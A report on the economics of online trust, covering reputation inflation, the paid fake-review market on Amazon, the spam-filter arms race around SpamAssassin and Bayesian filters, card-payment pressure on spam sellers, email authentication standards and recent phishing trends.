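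For example, suppose a seller can gain $50 by cheating one buyer, and an established seller earns $5 more per sale than a new one. If a newcomer needs only four sales to become established, starting again costs $20, so cheating is profitable. Cheating becomes unprofitable if it takes more than ten sales, but then every honest newcomer also has to make that many sales at lower profit. Better detection of bad service cannot entirely remove this cost, because the system can't distinguish an honest newcomer from a returning cheat.

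There are two ways to reduce it. A marketplace can charge an entry fee, which discourages people from rejoining but excludes some honest people who cannot pay. Or a trusted body can issue each person a single pseudonym for life, which stops them from starting again under a new name but requires someone to check who they are.

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur analysed the related problem of one party posing as many users, perhaps to outvote everyone else or to vouch for itself. He showed that without a central authority to certify identities, a system can prevent this only under unrealistic conditions. It could require every account to solve a computational puzzle at the same moment, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of an ordinary user could still run ten accounts. It could ask existing members to vouch for new ones, but an attacker with enough false accounts could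 use them to approve more.

eBay and Amazon are central authorities, so they can demand bank details or documents that a loose network of computers cannot. Stricter checks make each extra identity more expensive. They do little against a seller who recruits thousands of real people, each with their own account, and this is how the trade in Amazon reviews came to work.

### Reputation inflation

Ratings can also become less informative when nobody is cheating or threatening anyone. In June 2007, the average eBay user in Klein and colleagues' sample had 99.1% positive ratings, and at least half had 100%. Buyers can use such scores to spot a terrible seller, but not to tell a good one from a mediocre one.

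Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden use the term "reputation inflation" for the drift of ratings towards the maximum. They studied a large online market for freelance work, where clients rate the people they hire. A mildly disappointed client may not want to hurt a freelancer's chances of future work, and how much a rating harms a freelancer depends on the ratings others receive. Four stars is praise when the average is 3.5 but a warning when it is 4.8, so at 4.8 a kind client gives five. That raises the average and makes the next four-star rating more damaging.

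Hui and colleagues cite earlier work by Horton and Golden, which found that better freelancers could not explain rising ratings on the freelance site oDesk, now called Upwork. Horton and Golden attributed the increase to strong disincentives to leaving negative feedback. Clients' confidential ratings, which could not harm a freelancer in public, did not rise along with the public ones.

A new scale can restore some of the lost information. Soon after eBay introduced star ratings, most sellers had a perfect public record but very few averaged five stars. However, the averages were already tightly clustered by June 2008, when half of sellers had at least 4.75 stars and a seller with 4.35 was in the bottom 5%. A buyer who didn't know this might have thought 4.35 was a good score.

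### The market for Amazon reviews

Sellers can buy better ratings than they have earned. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On an average day in 2020, they found about 23 such groups, with about 16,000 members each and more than 500 new requests per group. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but replacements soon appeared.

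Sellers designed the exchange to look natural. A seller posted a photograph of a product and told the reviewer which words to search for on Amazon, because a direct link might have given the scheme away. The reviewer bought the product at full price, waited about ten days, and posted a five-star review, ideally with photographs. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid the reviewer extra, an average of $6.24. Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer had bought the item.

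He and colleagues worked out when this pays. Let *P* be the price, λ the share of the price left after production costs, *c* Amazon's commission, *t* sales tax and *f* PayPal's fee, all as shares of the price. With no extra payment to the reviewer,

cost of one fake review = *P*(1 − λ + *t* + *f* + *c*)

profit on one genuine sale = *P*(λ − *c*).

The number of extra genuine sales a fake review must generate to break even is its cost divided by the profit per sale. Suppose two products each sell for $25, with an 8% commission. One costs $15 to make, so a fake review costs the seller about $19, each genuine sale earns $8, and the review breaks even after 2.4 extra sales. The other is better made and costs $20, so a fake review costs about $24, each genuine sale earns only $3, and the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews therefore favour the worse product, which is cheaper to make. Using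 them to attack competitors is unattractive, because the attacker would have to buy the rival's product at full price.

Researchers followed about 1,500 Amazon products that bought reviews between October 2019 and June 2020. When first observed, the products averaged 4.4 stars, slightly more than competing products, and only 94 were in their first month on the site. After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. The average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars but began to fall within two weeks. Estimated sales grew from about 16 units a week to 20.

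Many sellers cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so those figures alone cannot isolate the effect of the reviews. Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020 provided a better test, because some sellers had bought reviews just before or during the purge and received little benefit. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio) compared them with sellers who had bought at other times and estimated that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

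Within eight weeks of the last recruitment post for fake reviews, the average weekly rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars, and the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, especially for young products. Buyers had apparently received something worse than the reviews led them to expect. This suggests that the fake reviews did not work as some economists had argued they might, like advertising that helps good but unknown products find their first customers.

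Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of all reviews for these products. It seems to have chosen them fairly well, since the deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars and the surviving ones 4.24. But deletion took more than 100 days on average, and by then the seller had usually gained the extra sales. If Amazon had blocked half of the fake reviews immediately and the seller of the cheaper product still had to pay for them, each surviving review would have needed to bring in almost five extra sales, instead of 2.4, to cover the cost of a blocked one as well. Deleting the same number three months later would leave that figure close to 2.4. The March purge shows that fast deletion can deprive sellers of the benefit, although the study does not report how many honest reviews the purge removed.

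### Fines and AI-written reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought its first case over fake paid reviews in 2019. Morgan Lewis' *FTC Issues Final Rule on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) reports that a dedicated rule took effect on October 21, 2024, and made it easier for the FTC to seek penalties. The rule bans buying, selling and spreading fake reviews, and covers the suppression of genuine ones. Mondaq's *FTC Finalizes Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) gives the maximum penalty for a knowing violation as $51,744.

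Even a small risk of such a fine would matter. If each fake review carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of the maximum penalty, its expected cost to the seller of the cheaper product would rise from $19 to about $71, and the seller would need almost nine genuine sales to break even instead of 2.4. But this holds only if the FTC can collect the fine. He and colleagues found American trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China. For a seller beyond the reach of American courts, the chance of paying may be close to zero.

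The rule applies to AI-generated reviews but contains no requirements specific to AI, according to Mintz's *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Generated Fake Reviews* (2024). A language model can write a convincing review for almost nothing, but in the Amazon scheme the seller spent mainly on the product, taxes and fees. A model would save the reviewer some typing, but someone would still have to buy the item through an account with a plausible history.

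AI makes more difference on sites that accept reviews from anyone, as eBay did before 2000, because writing is most of the work of faking a review there. AI could also make fake reviews harder to remove on every site. The reviews that Amazon deleted were longer and had more photographs than the ones it kept, so even before language models were widely available, the effort put into a review did not prove it was honest. As text becomes easier to fake, a marketplace has to rely more on records of payments, deliveries and accounts.

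## Spam filters and the messages that evaded them, 1998 to 2010

An email filter has less information about a sender than a marketplace has about a seller, because anyone can email a stranger without a record of payments or deliveries. The filters of the early 2000s therefore relied heavily on the message itself, which the spammer controls.

### Two ways to score a message

SpamAssassin, a free and open-source filter, is the best-documented example of the rule-based approach. Each rule checks for one suspicious feature, such as a misspelling of "Viagra", and adds points to the message's score if it finds it. A message that scores more than a threshold, usually 5 points, counts as spam. The table scores one imaginary message twice, once with the points from version 3.1 and once with those from a later list of SpamAssassin's tests.

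| Feature | Points in version 3.1 | Points in the later list |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Dear Friend" | 0.811 | 2.683 |
| Offers drugs with no prescription | 3.200 | 1.915 |
| Subject line all in capitals | 1.049 | 0.518 |
| Total | 5.060 | 5.116 |

Both versions would narrowly block the message. If the spammer wrote the subject line in lower case, the totals would drop to about 4.0 and 4.6, and the message would get through. Since the rules are public, a spammer can check this before sending anything.

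People write SpamAssassin's rules, and software sets the score for each one. According to SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*, early versions used a genetic algorithm and later ones a simple neural network, both to find the scores that produced the fewest mistakes on mail already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes a collection of about a million messages that some 15 volunteers had classified by hand. The target for version 3.1 was about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages. At that rate, someone who receives 50 legitimate emails a day would have one marked as spam about every seven weeks.

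A Bayesian filter needs no handwritten rules. It compares a user's spam with their legitimate mail and works out how strongly each word points to spam. Paul Graham, who later founded Hacker News, popularised the method in two essays. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002), he gives the example of the word "cash" appearing in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones. Its spam probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971. When a new message arrives, the filter picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

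probability of spam = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ / [*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₅)].

In Graham's own mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. A message judged on those two words alone would have a 99.97% chance of being spam. Adding the name of one of Graham's friends, with a spam probability of 0.01, would lower that to 97%, still above his cutoff of 90%. A second such name would lower it to 25%, and the message would reach his inbox.

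Graham's filter gives words typical of legitimate mail as much weight as words typical of spam. This protects legitimate mail that mentions sex, but it also lets spammers evade the filter if they can guess which words to include. Graham found one advertisement that had got through by luck because it mentioned several programming languages and Morris, the name of a friend.

### Why Graham and Gates expected to win

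In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) recalls spending six months writing filter rules before he tried statistics. Looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. The last few per cent were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. His Bayesian filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail.

He knew that a good result on current spam proved little. He wrote that most earlier defences had worked like pesticides that breed resistant insects. But he thought Bayesian filters would be different because they could learn from each new batch of spam. If spammers replaced a letter with a zero to disguise a word, the disguised spelling would soon become stronger evidence of spam than the original, since nobody else used it. Padding a message with random words would not help either, because neutral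 words rarely rank among the 15 the filter uses to score a message. The most innocent words differ for each user, and a spammer has no way to look them up. Above all, spammers could change their servers and addresses but still had to deliver a sales pitch.

Graham also expected filters to put spammers out of business. One spammer charged $22,000 to send an advertisement to 250 million addresses. If filters cut the response a hundredfold, Graham reckoned, the same mailing would be worth $220, probably less than it cost to send. This is the break-even argument from the start of this report. Graham saw that it could fail, because the people who responded to spam, perhaps 15 in a million, might be the same people who never bothered to train a filter. So he urged email providers to supply filters that already worked.

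Graham was still optimistic a year later. In *So Far, So Good* (2003), he reported that spammers had begun designing messages to beat Bayesian filters, but that his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

Bill Gates was just as hopeful but for different reasons. When he told an audience at Davos in January 2004 that spam would be solved in two years, he was not relying on filters. They would not be the "magic solution", he said, because spammers were already putting random words in subject lines, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gates vows to have spam swallowed in two years*. CBS News' *Gates* describes the three methods he preferred:

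- The sender solves a puzzle that only a human can solve.
- The sender's computer solves a puzzle that takes little effort for a few messages but is prohibitively expensive for millions.
- The sender risks a small payment, which the recipient collects if the message is unwanted.

Gates expected payment to win in the long run. All three methods make sending more expensive, whereas Graham's filters reduced what a spammer could earn. In Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*, a Microsoft spokesman predicted more cautiously that spam would fall to "a very manageable level". Spam then made up about 60% of email.

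### The surge of 2006

In mid-2006, people generally believed that better filters were beating spam, according to *Spam is Back*, a December 2006 blog post from Princeton CITP. One venture capitalist had called spam a solved problem.

By 2006, the lull in spam had ended. Mail & Guardian's *Spam is back with a vengeance* (2006) cites an estimate by the security company IronPort that daily spam rose from 31 billion messages in October 2005 to 61 billion in October 2006. Another company, Postini, put spam at 91% of all email.

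These figures include spam that filters blocked. InternetNews' *Has the 'SpamThru' Trojan Doubled Spam or Not?* (2006) reports a rare estimate of how much reached inboxes. Ferris Research, an analyst firm, found that spammers sent up to 20% more in the last quarter of 2006 than in an average earlier quarter, but that the amount reaching inboxes doubled. If both numbers are right, the share of spam passing the filters rose by about two thirds, for example from 3% to 5%. Postini reported a larger increase in volume, 59% in two months. All these firms sold filters or advice about them, so they stood to gain from alarm about spam.

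Much of the new spam put its sales pitch in a picture, where text filters could not detect it. Filter makers responded by recording fingerprints of known spam images. Spammers then varied the size of each image slightly so no two copies matched. Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) describes an animated version that flashed decoy frames with the word "BUY" for a hundredth of a second each and then showed the advertisement for 17 seconds. A filter could catch this by examining whichever frame stayed on screen longest. Spammers next cut the advertisement into transparent strips so no single frame contained all of it.

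Spammers used hijacked home computers to get past other defences. One was greylisting, in which a mail server asks an unfamiliar sender to wait. Legitimate servers do so, but spam software used to give up. By 2006 spammers controlled so many machines that they could tolerate the delay. They could also send fewer messages from each machine, which made the machines harder to identify and block.

Graham had considered image spam in 2002 and dismissed it, because he expected filters to catch it by its web link and its header (the part of a message that records its route). But in a popular fraud of 2006, spammers bought a cheap stock, praised it in millions of messages, and sold when the price rose. Victims bought the stock through their own brokers, so the messages needed no link that a filter could recognise.

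Gates's plan depended on making email more expensive to send, but the cost fell because spammers were using other people's computers without paying for them. Those computers might also have solved the computational puzzles he proposed, at their owners' expense.

An anti-spam executive quoted in CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* said that anyone could check the prediction by opening their inbox. That test is a little harsh on the spokesman's version of the prediction, since many people's inboxes did stay manageable. The surge in spam is better evidence against the idea that the contest between spammers and filters was settling down. It had seemed to be settling during a lull of a few months, but the lull ended when spammers found a new way to hide their sales pitch and sending became cheaper.

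### Six filters and twelve years of spam

We need a longer record to see whether 2006 was typical. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on the same 2.2 million spam messages, dating from 1998 to 2010. This tested each filter on spam from before and after its release. The messages came from spam traps, email addresses that exist only to attract spam. Guerra and colleagues turned off rules that consult outside sources, such as blacklists of known spam senders, because old copies of those lists were not always available.

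SpamAssassin's developers had replaced rules at a remarkable rate:

| Release | Rules | Added since previous release studied | Removed since previous release studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 655 | – | – |
| July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 |
| June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 |
| June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 |
| January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 |
| June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 |

More than half of the 2002 rules were gone nine months later. Over the whole period the developers made 1,088 additions and 1,268 removals, so the rule set shrank. A removed rule is only indirect evidence that spammers had dropped a trick, since developers might also remove one because it caught legitimate mail or because another rule worked better.

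Guerra and colleagues got more direct evidence by running the filters. They counted how many of each release's new rules an average message matched, year by year. After each release came out, the number fell, except for the 2009 release, which was probably too recent to show a decline. It fell more slowly for the 2002 release than for the others.

Guerra and colleagues also checked which of the six releases had the most rules matching each message. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. The January 2007 release came first for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues conclude that developers write rules for spam they have already seen, and that spammers start to change their methods as soon as the rules come out.

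That drop probably overstates how quickly the 2007 release became less effective. The release that outperformed it on 2007 spam was mostly the one from 2009, which nobody could have installed in 2007 and whose developers had the benefit of hindsight. A filter could also rank second and still block the messages.

The other reason concerns the traps. Wang, Irani and Pu used a longer run of the same archive in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* and noted a spike in volume during 2006. The archive's owner traced it to a single trap that accepted mail for any name at its domain. The trap had filled with near-identical messages, and he later shut it down. If many of the 2006 messages were copies of a few, a filter release could do very well on them and then lose its advantage when the trap closed, even if spammers had changed nothing. The general pattern does not depend on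 2006, since the other releases also did best on older spam.

Guerra and colleagues then sorted the messages into four groups based on which releases flagged them as spam. The table gives the share of each group that each release flagged.

| Group | Share of all messages | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
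| Caught from 2007 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Caught from 2009 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly missed | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

When these rates are weighted by group size, the 2002 release caught about 30% of the whole archive and the 2009 release about 87%. The improvement is real, but the comparison favours later releases because the archive holds more spam from later years. All the figures would presumably be higher with the blacklists turned on.

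The table also shows that a patch could take years. The messages in the second group became the most common kind of spam around 2004, but no release caught them reliably until January 2007. Guerra and colleagues noticed that developers seemed to write rules for a type of spam only once it passed about 10% of the total.

Newer filters also missed some old kinds of spam. Most of the messages in the last group date from before 2002, and an earlier version of SpamAssassin probably caught them. They then became rare, later releases had no effective rules for them, and the 2009 release missed virtually all of them. In 2010 they were becoming slightly more common again. Guerra and colleagues suggest running old and new filters together so that spammers cannot benefit from reviving an old trick.

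### Extinction and coexistence

In 2006 Calton Pu and Steve Webb proposed the term "extinction" for a spammer's trick whose share of spam falls to zero or nearly so after filters can detect it, and "coexistence" for one that spammers go on using. They applied 495 SpamAssassin tests to an archive of spam and classed 48% of the tests as extinct and 13% as coexisting. The other 39% fluctuated too much to classify as either.

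Guerra and colleagues give HTML disguises as one example of a spam technique that declined. Spammers used the code that formats an email to break up suspicious words, so that a word looked normal to the reader but reached the filter in fragments. The practice became common in 2003 and then slowly declined. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin first included rules against it in the 2004 release, and they take this as support for the view that detection drove it out. But the decline began at the end of 2003, so other filters may have started it.

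SpamAssassin could detect illegal characters in subject lines from 2003, but the share of spam containing them rose from about 1% before the rule to 5% after it, and fell only after 2008. The rule was a strong one, adding at least 3.36 points in version 3.1, two thirds of the score needed to block a message.

Most tricks became rarer after a filter release that detected them. Invalid message identifiers imitating Microsoft Outlook fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines all in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. But some of these declines would have happened anyway, because developers tend to write a rule when a trick is common, and a spam campaign at its peak will usually shrink whether or not anyone filters it.

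Of the ten persistent features that Guerra and colleagues list as examples, five concern the name that the sending computer gives to the mail server. Several of these five detect names typical of home internet connections. A spammer can change a subject line in seconds but can't easily make a hijacked home computer look like a company's mail server. As spammers came to use more hijacked computers, these features would have become more common even though filters penalised them.

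### A replication and a rule that lasted

Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated Pu and Webb's study with 169,274 spam messages that two South African mail systems received between 2003 and 2007. They classed 51% of tests as extinct, close to the original 48%. But they classed 31% as coexisting, more than twice the original share, and only 18% as fluctuating.

The agreement on extinction is weaker evidence than it looks. Pu and Webb had not published their method of classification, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent one, and it counted a test as extinct if it had never matched anything. A trick that no spammer had tried on these mail systems would also count as extinct. Irwin and Friedman themselves warn that differences in the messages, the filter version and the method severely limit the comparison. Their study does confirm the turnover of rules, since only 383 of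 the 795 tests in one series of SpamAssassin releases survived into the next.

Some rules lasted much longer than expected. In 2005, SpamAssassin's developers were discussing whether publishing a rule ruined it. In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, Justin Mason checked one that recognised how a certain spam program marked the boundaries between parts of a message. The rule matched 17% of the spam in the developers' collection and no legitimate mail. A contributor had proposed it publicly in May 2004, and it went out to users in September. Its success rate held steady over those four months and then declined slowly. It still caught a good portion of spam in May 2005, and was still worth about 3 points in the later list of tests used above.

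Mason chose this rule to show that a successful rule could last, so it is not typical. His explanations are plausible guesses. Many spammers may have used pirated spam software and had no access to updates. Evading SpamAssassin may also not have been worth the trouble when getting past AOL's filters would reach so many more potential customers.

### One opponent or many

Mason's rule kept working well after its release, as did many others. Many formal models of filtering assume that spammers act as a single clever opponent, in which case a published rule should soon stop working. In 2010, a year after the latest release, about 40% of spam still matched an older release better than the latest one. Nearly half of the spam arriving by then belonged to the group that SpamAssassin had been catching almost perfectly since 2007.

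Guerra and colleagues attribute this to differences among spammers. Some adopt new tricks early, while others keep using old software because they know of nothing better or think it still works. A new rule therefore drives the more skilled spammers to another trick but continues to catch the others. This explanation fits the evidence better than either the claim that every patch is soon useless or Graham's hope that spammers would run out of options. Individual tricks did die out, but the skilled spammers replaced them, and developers had to keep many of the old rules to catch the rest.

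It also means that a patch can be worth making even if the best spammers evade it within weeks. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, a review of the research, called the filters of the time "remarkably effective" but doubted that anyone would soon find a definitive solution. He listed the "commonly held" idea that filtering methods become obsolete as quickly as people invent them, and warned that many common beliefs about filters lack evidence.

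None of the trap studies can show how well users fared. A trap accepts every message, so it records what spammers sent, whether or not the large providers blocked it. Traps also receive no legitimate mail, so they cannot measure false positives. They may also miss whole kinds of spam. Wang and colleagues found image attachments in less than 5% of the archive's messages throughout the 15 years. In late 2006, however, IronPort put image spam at 25% of the total, and McAfee, another security company, put it at 65%, according to SC Magazine's *No slowing growth of image spam in 2006* (2007). Differences in what each counted as image spam may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

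Nick Feamster, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argued that content filters were "fighting a losing battle" because rewriting a message takes less work than building a filter. He proposed looking at how spam travels across the network, which is harder for a spammer to change.

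## Cutting spammers' income and checking senders, 2008 to today

From about 2008, part of the effort against spam shifted from recognising messages to finding what a spam business needs and can't easily replace. Spammers can reword a message in seconds, but they still need someone to collect customers' money. In October 2008 the FTC shut down an international spam network and froze its assets. Such action only works where a court has jurisdiction, and many spam businesses operated across several countries.

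*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) follows spam from the inbox to the delivered goods and divides the business into three stages. Advertising covers sending the message and getting the recipient to click. Click support covers the domain name and the computers behind the website. Realization covers taking payment and shipping the goods. By 2010 most spammers handled only the advertising, for a commission that was typically 30% to 50% of each sale. The sales programmes they worked for ran the online shops and arranged payment and delivery.

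One Viagra advertisement from October 2010 shows how many countries a single spam sale could involve. A network of hijacked computers sent the message, which linked to a Russian domain name. A machine in China translated that name into an address, and a machine in Brazil served the shop's pages. The payment page came from Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later a package arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

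The researchers collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and focused on sites selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. They identified 45 sales programmes behind 69,002 domain names. They then attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid card. Banks authorised 76 of the payments and completed 56, and the card issuer's records showed which bank had acted for the seller. There were only 13 such banks, and three of them handled payment for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

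| What the seller needs | Largest suppliers in the study | Alternatives | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar had almost 40% | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | One provider had over 10% | Thousands of providers, millions of hijacked computers | From about $30 a month |
| Card payments | Three banks had over 95% | Few banks accept such business | Days or weeks of checks, plus withheld revenue |

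Domain registration was also fairly concentrated, but a seller who lost one registrar could go to another the same day. Banks were harder to replace, because only Visa and Mastercard reached most Western customers, and a new merchant account required approval from a bank, a card network and usually a payment processor. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study and found only one new bank. Many programmes kept the same bank, and those that switched nearly always chose one already on the list.

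Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed a "financial blacklist" of banks. American card issuers would refuse certain kinds of online payment to the banks on the list. Investigators could discover a seller's new bank with one purchase, which takes less time than the seller needs to open a new account. In spam filtering, spammers had usually been able to adapt faster than defenders.

The 95% figure applies to three kinds of goods, whose sites accounted for 38% of the links collected. The stock frauds of 2006 did not have this weakness because they needed no merchant account.

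### Pressure on the banks

Card companies and brand owners soon tried something similar. In June 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk and introduced heavier fines for banks that broke its rules. Under agreements negotiated with the White House, a brand owner could buy a counterfeit and report the sale to the card network. The network would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act.

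McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results in *Priceless*. They followed 40 sales programmes over two years, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling counterfeit software, and completed 429 of 676 attempted purchases. They point out that a seller can replace a lost domain name within minutes for a few dollars, while losing a bank can mean going weeks without payments and losing hundreds of thousands of dollars. Banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days in case customers disputed their payments, so a shop with sales of $1 million a month would have had $300,000 to $600,000 at stake.

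In November 2011 a major software company began complaining about the merchant accounts of everyone it could find selling counterfeit copies of its products. The accounts usually disappeared within 30 days, and when sellers opened new ones the company complained again. Card sales of counterfeit software collapsed. Within weeks a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed, although two had survived. One of the sellers' four main banks failed at about the same time for unrelated reasons, which probably added to the damage.

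The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a programme after one of its merchant accounts went out of use.

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

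Although the sample is small, with complaints against only 32 pharmacy accounts and 16 software accounts, complaints seem to have forced pharmacies to change banks without putting more of them out of business. This is displacement in the strict sense, because the same seller reappears at another bank. Moving was expensive, however, since a seller could forfeit withheld revenue each time. One pharmacy advertiser complained in March 2012 that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

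McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. The software company pursued every programme and every new account, so even banks that specialised in risky business had no reason to accept these sellers. The complaints against pharmacies were less complete, and the pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable.

### How the sellers adapted

Because complaints began with a test purchase, some pharmacies tried to screen out the test buyers. They phoned new customers, asked for identity documents or refused orders that looked suspicious. These checks also drove away real customers. After one programme began requiring photo identification, an advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were being completed.

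Other sellers avoided complaints by changing what they sold. Only a brand's owner could object to its misuse, so two software-sales programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their bank accounts. Some pharmacies began offering generic drugs instead of brand-name ones.

Sellers responded in a third way by disguising their business. In 2010 their banks labelled close to 90% of pharmacy payments correctly. By the last two months of the study, about 70% carried a false label such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. These arrangements were fragile because a bank could close the account as soon as it noticed the disguise, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

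Sellers also tried other ways to get paid, including money transfers and cash on delivery. A few software sellers turned to PayPal and Bitcoin, without success. Their customers could go to another shop that still took cards.

In the break-even calculation, identity checks reduce the number of sales per delivered message, and forfeited deposits reduce the profit on each sale. Both raise the share of messages that must pass the filter before spamming pays, even if the filter has not improved. McCoy and colleagues measured payments and not the volume of mail, so it is unknown how much less spam people received as a result.

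### Checking who sent a message

Email originally let a sender put any address in the "From" line, much as anyone can write a false return address on an envelope. Three standards now make this harder:

- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature. The receiving server checks it against a key that the domain's owner has published.
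- With DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the owner says what receivers should do with messages that fail these checks. At least one check must also succeed for the domain that the reader sees in the "From" line.

The last condition matters because a spammer could otherwise pass SPF or DKIM with one domain while displaying a bank's domain to the reader.

For years these checks were optional for most senders. Expanded Ramblings' *Gmail Statistics (2026)* dates Gmail's requirements for bulk senders, those sending at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts, to February 2024. Yahoo announced almost identical rules, according to Campaign Refinery's *Email Security Updates for 2026 to Prevent Yahoo and Gmail Spam*. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail may reject messages that lack SPF and DKIM or send them to the spam folder, and senders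 lose access to Google's help with delivery problems if users mark more than 0.3% of their messages (15 in 5,000) as spam.

These rules make it harder to impersonate a domain whose owner has set up the checks properly. They also attach complaints to a domain, so a sender can't escape a bad reputation just by moving to another server. However, Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none", so a company can comply without asking receivers to take any special action against messages that forge its domain.

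The checks also don't show whether a sender is honest. A fraudster can register a domain that resembles a bank's and pass all three. Domain names are among the cheapest things a spammer buys, so this is the problem of cheap pseudonyms again. Spammers can also send mail through a reputable company's domain. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, describes fraudsters who used OpenAI's feature for inviting team members to send spam from genuine OpenAI addresses. A check of the sender's domain cannot catch this, because OpenAI did send the message.

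### How much spam there is, and how much arrives

Spam made up 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 by Kaspersky's count, and 91% in late 2006 by Postini's. The two companies monitored different customers, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that spam's share of email has fallen considerably.

Very little spam now seems to reach inboxes. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If one message in a thousand got through, Gmail users would receive about 14 million a day. There are commonly estimated to be 1.8 billion users, so each would receive one about every four months on average.

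That figure comes from Google, and outsiders cannot check it. It has barely changed in years. Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (2022) gives the same figure, as does ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, from a time when spam made up 50% to 70% of Gmail's incoming messages.

The 99.9% figure is also hard to reconcile with Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, which credits a new language model with blocking 20% more spam than before. A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam can't stop 20% more of the same mail, so the two figures must count different things. According to the same announcement, users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. That number is more useful because it comes closer to measuring harm, although users don't report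 scams they fail to notice.

The volume of spam fell further in 2026, at least in Russia. The email provider Mail handled 12% more messages in the third quarter but a third less spam, according to CNews' *Аналитика «Почты Mail» за III квартал 2026 г* (2026). CNews' *«Яндекс 360»: почтовые спамеры перешли к точечным атакам вместо массовых рассылок* (2026) reports that at Yandex, another Russian provider, spammers had been replacing mass mailings with small targeted ones. Targeted messages may do more damage than mass mailings, even in much smaller numbers.

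### Phishing, other channels and AI

Phishing, in which a message tricks people into revealing passwords or payment details, avoids the weakness that Levchenko and colleagues found, because a phisher has no goods to sell and so needs no merchant account. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* from APWG, an industry group, counted 3.8 million attacks in 2025, compared with 3.76 million in 2024. The annual count seems to be converging, but at a high level. Gmail alone blocks 100 million phishing attempts a day, according to *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026).

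APWG's figures also show how a defence can interfere with measurement. APWG recorded 45% fewer spam campaigns in the fourth quarter of 2025 than in the third, but some campaigns may have gone unreported because email systems had been stopping users from forwarding phishing messages to it.

Kaspersky finds that fraudsters increasingly use email only to make contact, then persuade the victim to continue on a messaging app or by telephone. The email may contain little that a filter can recognise, and the fraud takes place where the email provider can't see it. Text messages are also hard to control because senders can change identities. In a lawsuit described by Krebs on Security (2025), a Utah family accused the Republican National Committee of ignoring requests to stop texting them. One family member reported 27 messages from 25 different numbers, even after 20 requests to stop.

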